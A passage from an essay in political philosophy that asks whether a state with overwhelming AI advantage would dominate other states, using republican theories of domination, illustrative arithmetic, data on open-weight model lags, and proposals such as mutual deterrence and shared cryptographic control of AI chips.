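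Once people weigh security against domination, though, it matters how much of each a change brings. Suppose that moving from chaos to the present order gave the world 10 units of security and 4 units of domination, and that moving on to hegemony would add 2 units of security and 5 of domination. A person who gives a unit of each equal weight should accept the first change and refuse the second. Accepting the first shows that she will tolerate some domination for enough security, but not that she would tolerate any amount, or as much again for less security.

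This version of the argument succeeds if accepting hegemony is as good a deal as accepting the present order. If the alternative to hegemony were a war that would kill hundreds of millions, people who accepted domination to avoid smaller wars would need some further reason to refuse hegemony. But their acceptance of the present order is not evidence that a world without a hegemon would be that dangerous.

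Two further reasons might justify a refusal. First, the states that gain order are often not the ones that bear the domination. Citizens of a rich ally may accept the present exchange because the domination falls mostly on other people, but their acceptance doesn't bind those people. Second, some deals are harder to undo than others. In a note, Ronzoni makes a modest case for changing global institutions bit by bit, because each change is then a controlled experiment that can be reversed. Weak states can sometimes renegotiate with strong ones or look for a rival protector. If a deal with a hegemon turned out badly, they would have much less chance of leaving it, which is a reason to accept less domination in exchange for the same order.

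### What nobody can remove

On the feasibility version of the argument, if people accept the present order only because they have no choice, they should also accept a hegemon they couldn't remove. Calling something an injustice is pointless if no society could avoid it, which is why philosophers worry about "cheap domination".

Lovett's theory of justice seems to invite this argument. According to the abstract of *A General Theory of Domination and Justice*, it is wrong to perpetrate or permit "unnecessary" domination, and institutions should minimise "avoidable" domination. Once an irremovable hegemon was in place, its domination would be neither unnecessary nor avoidable.

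Before then it would be avoidable, if only by the state trying to become the hegemon. Tolerating what can't be avoided doesn't license creating more of it. A woman who has learnt to live with one incurable disease can object strongly to someone who is about to infect her with another, and her objection is stronger because the second disease will be incurable too once she has it.

Pettit makes a similar distinction about the state. Everyone has to live under some state, and he attributes this to historical necessity, so no particular state is to blame. But a state that forbids its citizens to leave has what Pettit calls corralling power, and citizens need a constitutional restriction to remove it. They can accept having to live under some state and still object to being forbidden to leave their own.

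He also holds that a complaint about domination doesn't need an offender to blame, and may be addressed to a bystander who can put things right. If a small country is weak because of geography and centuries of history, there may be no such bystander. But a complaint about a government that is deciding whether to give itself power over every other state should clearly be addressed to that government.

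A principle also keeps its authority when people can't fully apply it. Lovett (2016), in *Should Republicans be Cosmopolitans?*, argues that people owe economic justice to foreigners as much as to compatriots. He grants that the state system has no feasible alternative for now, so people will have to pursue economic justice abroad by different means, but he denies that this counts against the principle. Someone who can't free weak states from strong ones today can likewise keep her objection to domination and act on it wherever there is still a choice.

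Pettit says that people may have to settle in the interim for "a certain threshold of approximation" to the ideal, but this does not clearly favour lower standards. He is writing about the internal freedom of states, not relations between them, and he means the threshold as a goal for states that fall below it. It would be no use as a goal if it dropped whenever conditions got worse.

The feasibility version has some force once a hegemon exists. If nobody could overthrow it, its subjects would have no duty to try, and it would be silly to blame them for living with it. The proviso in Pettit's straight-talk test about what is remediable supports this. Even so, the subjects could truthfully say that they were unfree, and they could ask for limits on the hegemon short of its removal. If courts and treaties could lower the degree of domination from 0.9 to 0.7 on some scale, that 0.2 difference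 would be avoidable, and Lovett's principle would condemn the failure to remove it.

Excusing power because it has become permanent would also create a perverse incentive, since a state that expected to be excused would have reason to entrench itself as quickly and thoroughly as it could.

### A hegemon that lowers the total

The four versions all try to derive acceptance of hegemony from acceptance of something else. A better argument for hegemony appeals directly to what republicans want, starting with Lovett's rule of minimising the expected sum total of domination. As BIEN quotes it, the rule covers a society's future members as well as its present ones. It has the same form as utilitarianism, which Lovett describes as maximising the sum total of happiness and counting everyone's happiness equally. The rule gives no separate weight to who dominates whom or to how many masters there are.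 A hegemon that dominated everybody but ended all other domination might therefore reduce the total.

Lovett proposed the rule for the basic structure of a society. Suppose that it also applies to a world of ten states. In the first world, three powers leave one another alone, and each dominates the other seven states to a degree of 0.4, where 1 is complete domination. In the second world, one of the three has become a hegemon. It dominates the remaining nine states to a degree of 0.9 and stops them from dominating each other. The totals are:

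- Three powers: 3 × 7 × 0.4 = 8.4
- One hegemon: 9 × 0.9 = 8.1

Total domination is lower under the hegemon in this example. The scores are only illustrative, and nobody has measured domination between real states on such a scale. But they show that a republican who wants to minimise total domination can't rule out hegemony simply because it would involve the most intense domination of the available options.

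Other ways of counting give other answers. Suppose that 0.5 is the most domination that any state should have to put up with.

| Way of counting | Three powers | One hegemon | Better world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over all relationships | 8.4 | 8.1 | One hegemon |
| Relationships above 0.5 | 0 | 9 | Three powers |
| States whose added exposure is above 0.5 | 7 | 9 | Three powers |
| Total excess above 0.5, state by state | 4.9 | 3.6 | One hegemon |

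If the limit applies to each relationship, it forbids hegemony and permits the first world, where no power exceeds 0.4. But a weak state in the first world has three masters, so its total exposure is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, well over the limit. A per-relationship limit does not account for this total, just as the committee that audited the ward overlooked the nurses' combined powers. If the limit applies to each state's total exposure instead, seven states exceed it in the first world and nine in the second.

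On these figures, the seven weak states would gain from hegemony, since their exposure to domination falls from 1.2 to 0.9. The two former powers would lose, since theirs rises from 0 to 0.9. A weak state could therefore welcome the hegemon and still object to domination. It could also say, with some justification, that the powers objected to being dominated only once it happened to them.

### Whether the scores can be added

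The sum depends on adding three scores of 0.4 to get 1.2, which is odd on a scale where 1 means complete domination. If a score of 0.4 means that a power controls two-fifths of a state's choices, and all three powers control the same two-fifths, then each weak state is exposed in only 0.4 of its choices, and the total for the first world is 7 × 0.4 = 2.8, far below the hegemon's 8.1. If the choices the three powers control overlap only by chance, each weak state is exposed in 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784 of its choices, and the total is about 5.5.

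Having several masters can also protect a weak state. If one power threatens it, another may help, as sometimes happened with small countries during the Cold War. In that case 0.4 overstates what each power can do to it. But rival masters can also make incompatible demands, so that obeying one brings punishment from another, and the state may then be worse off than its scores indicate. Adding the scores is accurate only if these effects cancel out or don't exist.

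Lovett's formula also counts people, whereas the calculation counts states. Suppose each weak state has one unit of population and each of the two former powers has *k* units. Total domination under the hegemon is then 7 × 0.9 + 2*k* × 0.9, or 6.3 + 1.8*k*, while the first world's total stays at 8.4. The hegemon produces less domination only if *k* is less than about 1.17. If each power has a fifth more people than each weak state, the first world has less domination. Since great powers tend to be populous, counting each person equally makes the case for hegemony much weaker than counting each state equally.

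The words "expected" and "future" matter too. A hegemon that starts at 0.9 might increase its domination to 1, which would raise its total to 9. If the chance of that is more than one in three, its expected total is above the 8.4 for the rivalry between the three powers. Now suppose the hegemon stays at 0.9 for a century, while the rivalry would last fifty years and then give way to an order with a total of 4. Over the century, the rivalry and the order that follows it add up to 50 × 8.4 + 50 × 4 = 620, and the hegemony adds up to 100 × 8.1 = 810. The hegemony might do much better if it were short-lived, but that is unlikely if no coalition can resist it.

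A minimiser must also consider every available option, and there are rarely only two. If treaties and coalitions could hold each of the three powers to 0.3, the total would be 6.3, and both of the original worlds would contain avoidable domination. The argument for a hegemon therefore also needs the claim that no achievable world is better than the first. That claim may be defensible, but it is much harder to establish than the comparison between 8.1 and 8.4.

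### Minimising, thresholds and constraints

The rows of the table reflect different ideas of what republicans are trying to do. On a minimising reading, they want as little domination as possible overall. On a threshold reading, they want as many people or peoples as possible to be adequately protected, and they give less priority to domination below the threshold. On a constraint reading, nobody may subject others to domination above the threshold, even to rescue someone else.

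The threshold and constraint readings agree about the original example if the limit applies to each relationship. They disagree if the three powers dominate the weak states at 0.6 instead of 0.4. The world with three powers then contains twenty-one relationships above the limit, while the world with a hegemon contains only nine. A threshold theorist who counts relationships should therefore prefer the hegemon. On the constraint reading, the hegemon still may not dominate the other states, although the three powers must also stop dominating the weak states at that level.

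Each reading has a drawback. Minimising allows two peoples to be reduced to near-servitude because seven others gain a little. On a threshold reading, lowering the seven states' exposure from 1.2 to 0.9 does not count in the hegemon's favour, since they are above the threshold at both levels. A constraint may require a state to stand by while others do more of what it forbids. Most people's judgments seem to mix the three readings, and one can coherently want less domination overall while refusing certain ways of getting it.

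Pettit doesn't fit neatly under any of them. In *Republicanism* he treated non-domination as a goal that the state should promote, which is close to the minimising reading. His later idea of adequate protection works more like a threshold. Either way, he needs to explain why an arrangement that might promote the goal is still the wrong one to recommend, because it isn't enough to say that a hegemon would break a rule against dominating.

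Pettit addresses this in a note to his 2010 article on the law of peoples, where he sets aside an all-powerful benevolent state by distinguishing evaluative from addressive theory. An evaluative theory ranks possible worlds, whoever might bring them about. An addressive theory, the sort Pettit wants, makes recommendations to agents who could act on them. In his later paper, he says that a political ideal that identifies no agents who could do something about it is only "a metaphysical wish-list". He says a theory of global politics could address states, the international agencies that states set up, and non-governmental organisations.

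That is a fair reason to ignore a saintly superpower while no state could become one. It wouldn't be enough if some state could, because that state could then act on the proposal. But the proposal would be very peculiar advice, because if all three powers in the example followed it, each would try to become the hegemon, and the harm from the struggle might far outweigh the 0.3 difference between the totals. The seven weak states would also have to rely on the winner's good nature, and republicans have never thought that a slave should be content to rely on a master's.

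### Domination for the people's own good

Republicans value states for the sake of the people in them, so a hegemon's defenders might appeal to the freedom of individuals instead of states. Many governments are brutal, and if outside domination made their citizens freer at home, the loss to the state might be well worth it.

In a passage that Gädeke quotes in *The Domination of States*, Pettit calls dominating a collective body a pro tanto evil that "may well have compensating effects" when the body serves only a few of its members. He thinks it would be "madness" to treat protecting an oppressive state from outside control as an ideal, since that could amount to licensing "wholesale mayhem or murder". Laborde and Ronzoni, whom Gädeke also quotes, allow that in exceptional cases outsiders may have to infringe a state's freedom "for the sake of the overall minimisation of domination".

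Gädeke replies that a people has something to lose even under a dictator. She imagines a brutal regime in a small country that a far stronger neighbour dominates. Guerrillas overthrow the dictator and set out to build a free state, but they can do so only as far as the neighbour approves or doesn't care. The people lacked the power to make the state their own before the revolution, and they still lack it afterwards. This seems right, and it answers the thought that a dictator's subjects have no control for a foreign master to take. Those subjects can still build a new state unless a foreign power prevents them.

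She also doubts that anyone could calculate the gains and losses. A regime that tyrannises its citizens politically may still protect their currency and contracts against powerful outsiders, so weakening the regime can hurt its citizens. Foreign powers often work with local elites. The philosopher Rainer Forst describes people who live under "multiple domination", where warlords or governments at home dominate them and outsiders partly dominate and partly cooperate with those rulers. Critics of democracy promotion say that imposed elections have often strengthened the groups already in charge. These are reasons to expect less from foreign domination than its advocates promise, though it might still occasionally help.

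Gädeke's next objection doesn't depend on the results. Somebody has to judge whether the gains to individuals outweigh the loss to their state. If the strong state makes that judgment alone, it is already deciding the fate of others at its own discretion, which is what it was supposed to justify. She writes that no moral reason, however good, can make arbitrary power non-arbitrary.

That is true, and it follows from the definition of arbitrary power. But a minimiser can accept that the hegemon would dominate, and that this would be bad, and still hold that every available alternative is worse. Gädeke also needs something like the constraint reading to conclude that the domination can't be justified. Her objection is most effective against a hegemon that claims to act in its subjects' name.

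Finally, Gädeke points out that interference is an event, while domination is a continuing relationship. A state can't begin dominating people to stop a massacre and cease when the killing ends. Interference is enough to stop the massacre, and other states can interfere under common rules that the people affected help make. Gädeke's view therefore allows the world to act when governments murder their citizens, but asks it to build institutions that could authorise a rescue without giving the rescuer permanent power over the rescued.

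Such institutions would need enough force to succeed, and that force can itself dominate. They are also slow to build, so they offer little help to people in danger now. But the distinction means that states can seek protection, the most attractive reason for wanting a hegemon, without accepting hegemony. The seven weak states in the example can ask a strong state to protect them on terms they can enforce and revoke. Such a protector would score well below 0.9, because its power would no longer be uncontrolled.

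## Whether AI hegemony would cross a threshold

Whether weak states could hold a state with superior AI to terms they can enforce and revoke depends on how far ahead that state is, how much they rely on its technology, and whether anyone could still penalize it for breaking those terms.

### Hegemons that dominate and hegemons that don't

Scholars of international relations often divide hegemons into benevolent ones, which provide public goods such as open trade and stable money, and coercive ones, which make weaker states contribute. Lanoszka (2011), in *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness*, finds this contrast hard to apply. A weak state may agree only because it is afraid to refuse, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it consents. Making others pay towards a public good isn't clearly oppressive, since every government taxes its citizens. Nobody has established how much coercion turns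 a benevolent hegemon into a coercive one.

Lanoszka proposes asking whether the hegemon dominates. In what he calls a hierarchy of domination, weaker states depend on the strong state's goodwill for their political survival, whereas in a hierarchy of non-domination the strong state may threaten and pressure them without their survival depending on it. His extreme example of domination is Mytilene, a city in the Athenian Empire. After crushing a revolt there, the Athenians planned a massacre and then called it off. Lanoszka thinks the reprieve only made the relationship clearer, because it showed that the city survived because Athens allowed it.

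*Beyond consent and coercion* (Lanoszka 2013) adds a condition about exit. A dominated state can't withdraw peacefully by its own decision. Under non-domination, the strong state has something like a power of attorney for an agreed purpose, and the weaker state can end the contract or let it expire. The paper applies this framework to Soviet relations with Central-Eastern Europe and American relations with Western Europe during the Cold War. Soviet troops overthrew Hungary's government within days of its 1956 announcement that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, whereas the United States moved its troops out of France when France left NATO's military command in 1966.

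But a state can leave an agreement and still be subject to the other party's power. After France withdrew from NATO's integrated military command in 1966, the United States could still have done it great harm. A state with overwhelming AI might let others leave any treaty with it, because its power wouldn't depend on treaties. The ability to exit is therefore only one of several things to examine.

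### How far ahead the leaders are

The best publicly available AI models are American, and their developers keep the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, private. Other developers release "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag by finding when a private model first matched its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one was 177 days behind. These figures change constantly; Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier.

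Other measures give somewhat longer lags. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, which implies that the best private models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret contents. Developers can prepare more easily for public tests, so the longer figure may be more accurate.

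All these figures compare open models with private ones, so they only roughly indicate the gap between China and the United States. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

A country with a good model also needs chips to run it. The Chinese developer Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, as Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Most countries are worse placed than China, because they have no leading developer and buy their chips abroad.

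A lead of a few months falls well short of hegemony, but people disagree about whether leads will stay that short. According to Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), some expect rivals to imitate each breakthrough quickly, while others think catching up will become slower and more expensive. Fully automated AI research could turn a short lead into a large one. *Superintelligence Strategy* points out that a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. At that rate, a 93-day lead would equal about two and a half years of progress at the old pace. A rival that automated its own research would speed up too, but the leader might already have used its advantage by then.

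### Who wants a decisive lead

Some supporters of American primacy want leadership without anything like hegemony. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, predicts that the United States will probably stay ahead if its government works well with technology firms. It also warns that politicising this relationship could make foreign partners mistrust American technology and slow its adoption abroad. That warning makes sense only if those partners can choose which technology they use.

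The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress, has gone further and suggested a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue against this in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They think rivals would spot the project by satellite and attack it rather than accept permanent inferiority. They prefer mutual deterrence, in which each major power stands ready to sabotage any other's bid for a monopoly. Their methods would range from spying and hacking to, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres.

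Other critics of racing doubt that this would work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of ballistic attack, which would be dangerously unstable.

This debate is mostly about war and losing control of AI, but it also bears on domination. A rival's ability to sabotage a bid for hegemony is an outside check, because it restrains a state whatever that state intends, but only the strongest countries have this ability. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want to keep advanced chips from "rogue actors", a term they apply to small pariah states as well as terrorists. There are good reasons to keep chips from terrorists, but a policy like this could let the major powers check one another while increasing their joint power over everyone else.

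Republican theorists have written about AI mainly as a threat to individuals. *Digital Domination* concerns advertising and social media algorithms, and Maas's *Freedom in the Digital Age* starts from the power of online platforms. Wood's *Republican International Relations* discusses power between states in general, and argues that individuals may be able to enjoy non-domination only if all nations are equally powerful or a global sovereign protects the weaker ones. No republican author seems to have applied tests like Pettit's to AI hegemony, so the assessment below is this report's own.

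### Three kinds of advantage

Ines's country, which dropped its labour law when a larger neighbour threatened its fruit exports, might face a state with superior AI in three situations. That state might be some months ahead of its rivals, it might control the AI that Ines's country can no longer do without, or its advantage might be so large that no coalition could resist it. The table compares these situations with facing a great power today, from a small country's point of view.

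| | Great power today | Lead of some months | Lasting dependence | Overwhelming advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of interfering | Often low against small states, high against rivals | Slightly lower | Very low, since it can withhold a service | Close to zero against anyone |
| Choices exposed | Mainly trade, defence and some laws | Much the same, with weaker computer security | Whatever relies on the AI | All of them |
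| Exit | Costly, but other partners exist | As today | Years of rebuilding | None |
| Coalitions | Sometimes deter it | As today | Could build a substitute | Can't deter it |
| Binding remedy | Rare | Rare | Mostly up to the supplier's own courts | Only if the hegemon allows it |
| Reversibility | Over decades | Within months, if rivals catch up | Slow | Perhaps never |
| Straight talk | Hard for many small states | As today | Hard for every dependent state | Impossible for every other state |

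A lead of a few months adds fairly little to what a great power can already do. Suppose its AI can find flaws in other countries' software three months before anyone else's can. The great power could break into the ministries of Ines's country more easily than before, for as long as it kept that lead. But its rivals could still retaliate, and Ines's country could still buy AI from them.

The greater danger is that a state with a short lead in AI might use it to gain a long one, for example by disabling its rivals' AI projects. Pettit distinguishes having a power from perhaps acquiring one, so until the leading state can extend its lead this way, other states face only a risk of hegemony. They have good reason to object while they can still do something about it.

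### When a country can't do without another's AI

Dependence could arise without any threat or conquest. Suppose the hospitals, ports and tax offices in Ines's country all come to run on AI that a foreign government licenses month by month. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a technical way to enforce such licences. AI chips could need regular cryptographic permission from a trusted authority and stop working without it, much as an owner can remotely disable a stolen iPhone. The proposal is meant to stop smuggling, but a government that issued the permissions could also withhold them from a country whose labour law it disliked. It could do so by letting the monthly permission lapse, without sending troops or closing a border.

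At the start, when the AI is simply an extra option, withholding it plausibly isn't interference, since nobody was owed it. After ten years, the hospitals may no longer have the staff or equipment to work without it, and losing it would leave them worse off than if they had never adopted it. A threat to withdraw it then works like a sanction. Parliament can still pass the labour law, but the hospitals would lose their AI.

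The more it would cost a country to leave its supplier, the more the supplier can demand. If Ines's country values its labour law at 5 units and switching to another system would cost 20, parliament will give up the law. If switching would cost only 3, parliament will keep the law and change supplier. Open-weight models that are only a few months behind the leading models can therefore protect a country even if it never uses them, because they limit what its present supplier can demand.

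This protection isn't very secure. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in 2026 and decided against it. Moonshot could also stop releasing its weights. Copies that people have already downloaded would still work but gradually fall behind newer models.

Open weights also carry risks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry that open weights give terrorists access to dangerous capabilities. Krywko reports that Dean W. Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has argued that the dominance of open weights could lead to "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape". A country can value the exit that open weights provide and still accept some limits on what developers release.

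Countries can also build their own models. A public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. A national model may perform worse than the best foreign one, and the country may still need foreign chips, but no foreign government can withdraw the model. Smaller countries could share the cost. If a substitute costs 100 units and escaping dependence is worth 8 to each country, none will build it alone, but twenty could build it together for 5 each.

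A deeply dependent country would probably fail the straight-talk test on labour law, health, taxes and policing. This could be worse than anything most small countries face now, but the supplier would still have to reckon with rivals, and its customers could still combine against it.

### When no coalition could resist

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes weapons that might give one state a monopoly on power, including sensors that reveal every nuclear submarine, AI that locates mobile missile launchers, and defences that shoot down any missiles an enemy still launches. A state with all of these, and with cyberweapons that could shut down another country's infrastructure, would have little to fear from anyone. Pettit describes the limiting case of arbitrary power as interference "at no cost, with no difficulty, and subject to no opposition or obstruction", and no great power today can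 interfere with every other state in this way.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare a state that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The comparison omits the thousands of local allies who helped Hernán Cortés take the Aztec capital in 1521 and who could have deserted him. Conquerors have always needed soldiers, taxpayers and collaborators, which supports Gädeke's view that no single human agent could acquire the power to dominate without other people's support. AI that did the work of soldiers, engineers and officials would weaken that view, because a hegemon would need far fewer people to cooperate, both at home and abroad.

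An AI hegemon might protect Ines's country from its larger neighbour, as a benevolent world policeman would, but neither country could then find an ally stronger than the hegemon.

### Losing every outside check at once

If there is a principled line among these cases, it is the point at which a state is no longer subject to any outside check. Beyond that point, no other agent, and no group of agents who could realistically act together, can deter the state from interfering or undo its interference afterwards.

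Other states can deter the state from interfering in some matter if a workable coalition could impose a penalty greater than what the state would gain. The state has crossed the threshold when, for everything it might seriously want, the gain would exceed any penalty a workable coalition could impose, and nobody could reverse what it did.

The line falls here because outside checks can substitute for one another. A tribunal protects Ines only if every part of it works, but a small country may be safe as long as one check on a strong state works. Suppose a great power faces five independent checks, such as a rival's weapons, a coalition's sanctions and a competing supplier, and each fails half the time. The chance that all five fail is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. With four checks it is about 6%, with three 12.5%, with two 25%, with one 50% and with none 100%. Losing the last check therefore raises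 the risk more than losing any of the others.

It also matters whether the checks fail independently. A state that builds a better missile defence makes its rivals' weapons less effective but not their trade sanctions, so the rivals have time to respond. A very large lead in AI might defeat weapons, sanctions and competing suppliers together, in which case having five checks would be little better than having one.

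As long as other states retain some check on the hegemon, they can also use it to rebuild the checks they have lost. Once they lose the last one, they could recover their protection only if the hegemon allowed it, just as a slave without legal rights depends on his master for any improvement. The hegemon's own voters and judges might still restrain it, but other states would have no control over them.

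The line differs from the threshold of adequate protection, which applies to one people at a time. Many peoples may already lack adequate protection, but if one state escaped every outside check, no people could have it, except perhaps that state's own. Someone can therefore admit that the present order leaves Ines's country badly exposed, yet accept it because strong states still face some resistance. The same person can consistently reject an order in which strong states would face none.

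The line is vague. In the earlier example, 190 countries with a combined penalty of 9.5 couldn't stop a hegemon from taking something worth 10. They could stop it if each raised its penalty from 0.05 to 0.053, or if the hegemon wanted something worth only 9. A state might therefore escape outside control first in the matters it cares about most. Still, a state that no coalition could harm or resist at all has clearly crossed the line, and a state that is three months ahead clearly hasn't.

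The loss of every outside check is enough to distinguish hegemony from the present order, but people can have strong objections to domination well before that point. Suppose a state controls every country except one, which can defend its independence with a few hidden submarines. One outside check remains, yet all the other peoples are at the hegemon's mercy. A hegemon might even leave a harmless rival in place so that it could deny having crossed the line.

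### Small states and nuclear weapons

Small states can do little against great powers on their own, but they would still be worse off without the remaining checks, because they can sometimes get help. In 1956 Britain and France invaded Egypt together with Israel to regain control of the Suez Canal. Egypt could not have driven them out alone, but the United States put financial pressure on Britain, and the invasion failed. Egypt was lucky that American interests favoured it, and other small countries have waited for help that never came. Still, an attacker has to take even a one-in-four chance of outside help into account, whereas a hegemon would not have to, because nobody would be strong enough to help its target.

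This reply has little force for some peoples. If a country has always been under one neighbour's control and nobody has ever helped it, a hegemon that restrained the neighbour might be an improvement. Its citizens would mainly lose the prospect of finding an ally later. That prospect can be valuable, as it was for colonies that became independent when their rulers grew weaker, but people in urgent danger may reasonably care more about protection now.

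Another objection is that AI might not overcome nuclear deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* allows for this with its category of subnuclear dominance, which a state might achieve with cyberweapons and advanced drones. Its rivals' nuclear deterrents would still be an outside check on its power, so the state would not fully cross the threshold.

However, a nuclear threat is believable mainly when a country's survival is at stake. No government would start a nuclear war over company tax or compensation for dismissed workers, so a hegemon could still interfere in many of the sovereign liberties of a nuclear-armed country. The more than 180 countries without nuclear weapons would depend on someone else's willingness to risk a war for them. Anyone who relies only on the threshold would have to admit that subnuclear dominance falls short of it. But if domination also matters by degree, there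 is still a reason to reject subnuclear dominance, because it would expose far more choices to interference, in far more countries, than strong states do now.

States can also deliberately preserve a check on their own power. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to limit their missile defences, so that each would remain vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states should similarly agree not to fortify their largest AI data centres against attack. A republican would have a further reason to favour such an agreement, because it would keep every major power answerable to somebody.

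### A hegemon that ties its own hands

A hegemon might promise by treaty not to abuse its power, but a restraint it could lift alone would protect others only until it changed its mind. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after giving six months' notice, Russia still had enough missiles to deter an attack. The same notice would do little for states that had no way of resisting a hegemon.

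Sharing control is more promising. Suppose advanced AI chips worked only with permission from at least five of nine states, each holding one key. The leading state could not use its chips without the consent of four others, so it would no longer be a hegemon. *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions related ideas, including joint off-switches and AI inspectors that would report whether a facility was obeying the rules without revealing its secrets.

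The leading state might secretly build chips without locks. If that took two years and inspectors noticed at once, the other states would have two years to respond, but that would help only if they still had the means to. They therefore need to agree on shared control before the leader's advantage becomes overwhelming. After that, they could gain real power only if the leader chose to hand it over, although an irreversible transfer would end its hegemony just as effectively.

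Shared control could also create a group of masters. Any five key-holders could act together against the countries without keys, just as a coalition meant to restrain a great power can become a dominator. Such a body might resemble Wood's global sovereign, but it would avoid dominating weaker states only if they had some control over it. For example, keys could rotate, and countries without one could have a right to challenge decisions before independent judges. Lanoszka's account suggests that the arrangement should also have a limited purpose and its members should be able to leave or let it expire.

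### When the alternative is a worse hegemon

Someone may grant that a decent state with hegemony would dominate others, but argue that hegemony is coming anyway, so it is better for a decent state to achieve it first. This is the trade-off version of the argument from existing domination, except that the alternative is a brutal hegemon rather than disorder. The two hegemons might dominate equally, but most people would still have excellent reasons to prefer the decent one.

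Whether those reasons justify a bid for hegemony depends on how likely the brutal hegemon is. Suppose we score everything bad about each outcome, giving 3 to a world without a hegemon, 7 to one with a decent hegemon and 10 to one with a brutal hegemon. If a bid by the decent state has a 60% chance of success and otherwise leaves a brutal rival in charge, its expected score is 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 10 = 8.2. If the decent state doesn't bid, the brutal rival still has some chance *q* of winning, and the expected score is 3 + 7*q*. On these figures, the bid is worthwhile only if *q* is above about 74%.

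A lead of a few months doesn't suggest that any state is that close to winning outright, though fully automated research could change the odds. The bid would probably also raise *q*, because the rival would have the same reason to hurry. Each government tends to think it is the decent one, and its present leaders can't guarantee that their successors will be decent. There may also be better options than bidding or waiting, such as shared control of chips or the mutual deterrence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend.

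If the only alternative were a brutal hegemon, a republican could reasonably support a decent one, as someone might choose a kind master over a cruel one. But that would justify the decent hegemon's power only while the danger lasted. Once the rival could no longer win, the hegemon could begin handing keys to other states, and would need a new reason to refuse.
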